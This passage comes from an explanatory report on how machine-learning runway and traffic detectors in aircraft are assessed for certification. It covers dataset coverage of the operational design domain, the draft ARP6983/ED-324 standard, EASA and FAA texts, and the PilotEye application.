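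### Checking the images against the ODD

The draft joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, requires the applicant to state what makes the data good enough. Cappi and colleagues apply four of its criteria. The data source must be suitable, meaning that artificial images resemble what the real camera records, and the labels must be accurate. The dataset must be complete, meaning that it covers the ODD by the applicant's criteria. It must also be representative, meaning that it spans the full range of every ODD parameter, with each parameter distributed as the applicant specified. These definitions contain no numbers, so the applicant has to choose and justify the ranges and distributions.

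To check representativeness, Cappi and colleagues compared the training images with the test images. The runway's position in the image, the shape of its box and the share of the box it fills had similar distributions in both. But they assumed that the test set represents the ODD faithfully, and all but 94 of its 2,315 images are artificial, so the match is weak evidence about real approaches. In the few real images, the runway tends to sit lower and further to the right, apparently because of where the cameras were in the cockpits. They compared only geometric properties and left the comparison of artificial and real images, which the first criterion requires, for future work.

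Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of 12,212 LARD training images (64%) lie inside the landing cone. Cappi and colleagues report that the training positions span the whole cone. Both statements can be true if the images fill the cone and also extend beyond it, but citing all 12,212 images as evidence of coverage would overstate the relevant number by more than half.

The draft standard calls for applicants to trace the ODD to the data and the data back to the ODD, which would reveal such images. Removing them from training isn't always wise. Werner and colleagues note that a model can perform better if its ODD is wider than the conditions the system will meet, because examples from just outside the boundary help it near the boundary. But these images should not be counted as evidence.

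Full coverage of combinations is out of reach. If an applicant divides each of the six geometric parameters into three ranges and adds four kinds of light and five kinds of weather, the number of combinations is

3⁶ × 4 × 5 = 14,580

The LARD training set has 14,433 images, too few to supply one for each combination of conditions. Cappi and colleagues suggest reducing the number of combinations by looking for parameters that depend on one another. A weaker goal is to cover every pair of conditions. If the images were evenly spread, they would easily meet it, with about 720 for each pairing of light and weather. But covering every pair could still miss a failure that occurs only when low sun, a wet surface and a particular approach angle coincide.

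### A cue that nobody listed

A written ODD covers only the properties someone thought of. According to Werner and colleagues, the developer assumes that any property missing from the table has no effect on the system, and must then validate that assumption. But a developer can validate it for a property, such as tyre marks or compression, only after someone has thought of it.

LARD 2.0 shows that a written ODD can leave out features a detector relies on. All five of its renderers produced images in clear daylight from positions in the same landing cone, so all of them met the same ODD. The detector trained only on X-Plane images still did poorly on images from the other four.

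Cappi and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They ask experts which features a person uses to recognise a runway, and sort them by how much they should matter:

- The detector should need the runway's four-sided shape, its clear edges and its main markings.
- It may use a control tower, taxiways or tyre marks, but must cope without them.
- The colour of the surrounding vegetation, buildings, mountains and water should make no difference.
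- Features of a look-alike, such as cars or a central divider on a motorway, should count against a detection.

After training, the developer uses explainability methods to highlight the parts of an image that influenced the detector's answer. If these methods highlight the vegetation, the detector has a bias, and the developer should change the training data or retrain.

Such a check works best for cues that appear in a separate part of the image from the runway. A detector might depend on the unnaturally sharp runway edges that one renderer draws. The check would then highlight those edges, where a good detector should also look, and wouldn't reveal that the detector would fail on the softer edges of a real photograph. The check also can't reveal whether a detector depends on haze, noise or compression, because these affect the whole picture.

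Changing the source of the images is a better way to find unnamed cues. A new renderer, camera or airport alters many properties at once, including ones that nobody listed, and a fall in performance shows that at least one of them matters. Once the developer has found out which, they can add it to the ODD or retrain the model to ignore it. If performance holds up, the evidence covers only the sources tested, so good performance on five renderers doesn't guarantee the same on a sixth, let alone on a real camera.

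### From a finished model to an aircraft in service

Once training ends, the applicant freezes the model and verifies that version. An engineer then moves it onto the aircraft's computer, where rounding the weights to save memory can change its outputs, so the applicant has to verify it again there. The draft standard covers only models that don't adapt in use, which excludes the test-time adaptation described earlier. SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as ordinary software, which is qualified if and only if it is correct.

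EASA suggests that an authority could ask the applicant at this stage whether the validation evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions" and how the applicant verifies the model as "meeting generalisation and robustness properties". The objectives alone don't tell an applicant which tests to run. Machine Learning Application Approval, a two-year research project funded by the EU's Horizon Europe programme and managed by EASA, looked for practical methods, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's announcement of the project's final report.

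The detector's errors pass through a corner detector and a solver before they affect the flight, so the applicant has to derive an error limit for each stage from a limit for the whole system. Cappi and colleagues call this derivation "non trivial" and leave it aside. They require the runway box to contain the whole runway with a margin of x pixels on each side, but don't give a value for x.

Development tools can also need approval, or "qualification". EASA says that an AI-based tool may not need it if someone fully and independently verifies the tool's output, but does need it if a safety-related activity relies on the output unchecked. By that reasoning, a developer who uses a diffusion model to turn simulated images into dusk scenes should either check the runway's corners in the resulting images or qualify the model.

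EASA wants to know how the operator will detect "performance degradation, data drift" and other problems after approval. A monitor on board can do part of this by rejecting an image when a value leaves its range. But the ODD also specifies distributions, which no single image can violate, so detecting a shift in them takes data from many flights. If the ODD expects 5% of approaches at dusk and the airline starts to fly 10%, it would log about 20 dusk approaches in 200 instead of 10. Chance alone would typically cause a deviation of about 3, so the change would be clear.

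A replacement part or software update can change the ODD without anyone noticing. If the camera's manufacturer updates its image-sharpening software, for example, an unchanged detector will receive different inputs. EASA lists configuration control (recording exactly which versions are installed) as part of AI assurance. For a vision system, that record should include the camera's image processing as well as the model's weights.

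### Which texts have legal force?

EASA has published three texts on these matters since 2024, and none of them is binding yet. The table also includes the joint standard.

| Text | Date | What it covers | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | March 2024 | Machine learning that assists people or works with them | Guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | General specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposal, comments closed in March 2026 |
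| Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Adds advanced automation and further AI techniques | Draft guidance, comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Not yet published | How to develop and assure aircraft systems with machine learning | Draft industry standard |

The objectives quoted above come from Issue 02, which sorts systems by the human's role. A Level 1 system assists a person, and a Level 2 system takes decisions or actions under human oversight. A display that shows a pilot where the camera has found the runway would probably be Level 1, and a system that steers towards it under the pilot's supervision would be Level 2. When EASA published the paper, it said it intended the paper to inform both rules and "acceptable means of compliance", which are methods it accepts for meeting a rule.

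The proposed Issue 03 adds Level 3, in which the human may be remote or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. EASA (2026) describes Issue 03 as the last concept paper in its current plan.

EASA consults on new rules by publishing a Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA). NPA 2025-07 sets out general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. In September 2026, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments, and that a second proposal would adapt the specifications to individual areas of aviation. Anyone seeking approval for a runway detector therefore has to plan for requirements that may still change.

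The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies to aircraft systems only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that later aviation rules on AI safety components must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, set out in Chapter III, Section 2. These requirements include accuracy, robustness, and data that are "relevant, sufficiently representative" and suited to the setting in which the system will be used. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the Act.

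The EU has already revised this arrangement once. In May, member states' representatives agreed on a text that amends both the AI Act and the aviation regulation to simplify how the AI rules apply, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The revised law entered into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

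### The joint standard and the FAA

SAE International and EUROCAE set up their joint committee in 2019, with members from industry, universities and the authorities. The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 will cover only supervised learning that finishes before the aircraft enters service, and only at design assurance level (DAL) C or lower. These levels run from A, for functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. At level C, a failure would noticeably reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload.

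That limit excludes the most ambitious landing systems. If a wrong position close to the ground could steer an aircraft into terrain, the function would normally fall under DAL A or B, so the applicant couldn't use the new standard for it. The FAA's July 2026 paper on a runway alignment system deals with DAL A, so its argument has to go beyond what the standard will offer. A designer could instead use the camera only to cross-check other instruments, which might lower its function to DAL C.

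The limit also makes the required failure rate easier to demonstrate. On large airliners, the usual maximum rate for level C failures is one in 100,000 flight hours. To demonstrate that rate, a fleet of a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need less than two weeks without a failure, compared with the about 340 years calculated earlier for the most severe failures. A developer of equipment for light aircraft would have far fewer aircraft, though, and would have to rely much more on simulation.

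Publication of the standard has been delayed. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first vote and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and other supporting material are due in June 2027, so the first applicants will have to interpret the standard without them.

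The FAA is proceeding in steps, starting with lower-risk uses, and distinguishes models that are fixed after training from models that keep learning. In 2025 it hosted the meeting where the committee presented its draft, and it handles individual products under its existing procedures. The American research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers work done between September 2021 and September 2024, still finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

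### A traffic detector under review

The most advanced certification application is for PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the American avionics maker Avidyne. Its cameras look for other aircraft, including gliders, drones and aeroplanes that don't broadcast their position, according to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*. In December 2021 Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which permits a change to an existing type of aircraft. It asked EASA to validate the certificate at the same time. Daedalean has also been working on a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista.

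By June 2025 the two authorities had visited Daedalean several times and finished two of four audits, according to the trade magazine AIN (*Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots*, 2025). The first two audits usually examine the plans and the development, and the last two examine the verification and the finished product. Most of the evidence on how the detector performs in unfamiliar light or weather would therefore have come up in the last two. Both versions were to meet DAL C, and the company expected certificates by the end of 2025.

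That date passed without an announcement. In October 2025, the American pilots' association AOPA wrote that no authority had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. The defence company Destinus (2026) announced in January that it had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. Daedalean's chief executive took charge of military programmes, although Destinus said that work on civil aviation would continue. Destinus describes Daedalean's technology as "certified" in the press release but names no certificate, authority or aircraft. Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have announced an approval since, so the limits on light and weather that a certificate would impose aren't public.

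If PilotEye is approved, its approval will show that both authorities accept a particular body of evidence for a learned vision system at DAL C. That acceptance wouldn't carry over directly to landing. When a traffic detector misses a glider in haze, the pilot still relies on looking out of the window, as pilots do now. A pilot who has come to trust the detector may look less carefully, and EASA warns of this kind of over-trust. A landing system that reports the runway in the wrong place could mislead the pilot or the autopilot when there is very little time to recover.

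### Cars and medical devices

Werner and colleagues borrowed the standards for road vehicles because they are the most developed for describing operating conditions. As Cappi and colleagues explain, ISO 34503 separates the operational design domain (ODD) from the "target operational domain", the real conditions a vehicle may meet. Nobody can fully specify those conditions, so the designer has to match the ODD to them as closely as possible and make sure the system switches off outside the ODD.

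American regulators don't check this before a car goes on sale, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA can investigate afterwards, as it did after Teslas crashed in glare and fog, and can press for a recall. An aircraft maker needs approval first. If it lacked evidence that a landing system worked at dusk, the authority could use the aircraft's flight manual, which crews must follow, to forbid using the system then.

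Medical regulators put more weight on what happens after approval. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international group of device regulators, covers the whole life of an AI device, not only its first approval. In the United States, regulators can authorise a device together with a plan for specified later changes to its model, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. This could help a hospital that buys a new scanner, if the plan covered retraining on images from that scanner and set the tests that the new version had to pass. An aviation equivalent would suit an airline that replaces its cameras, since it would otherwise be unclear how much of the original evidence still applied to each new camera.
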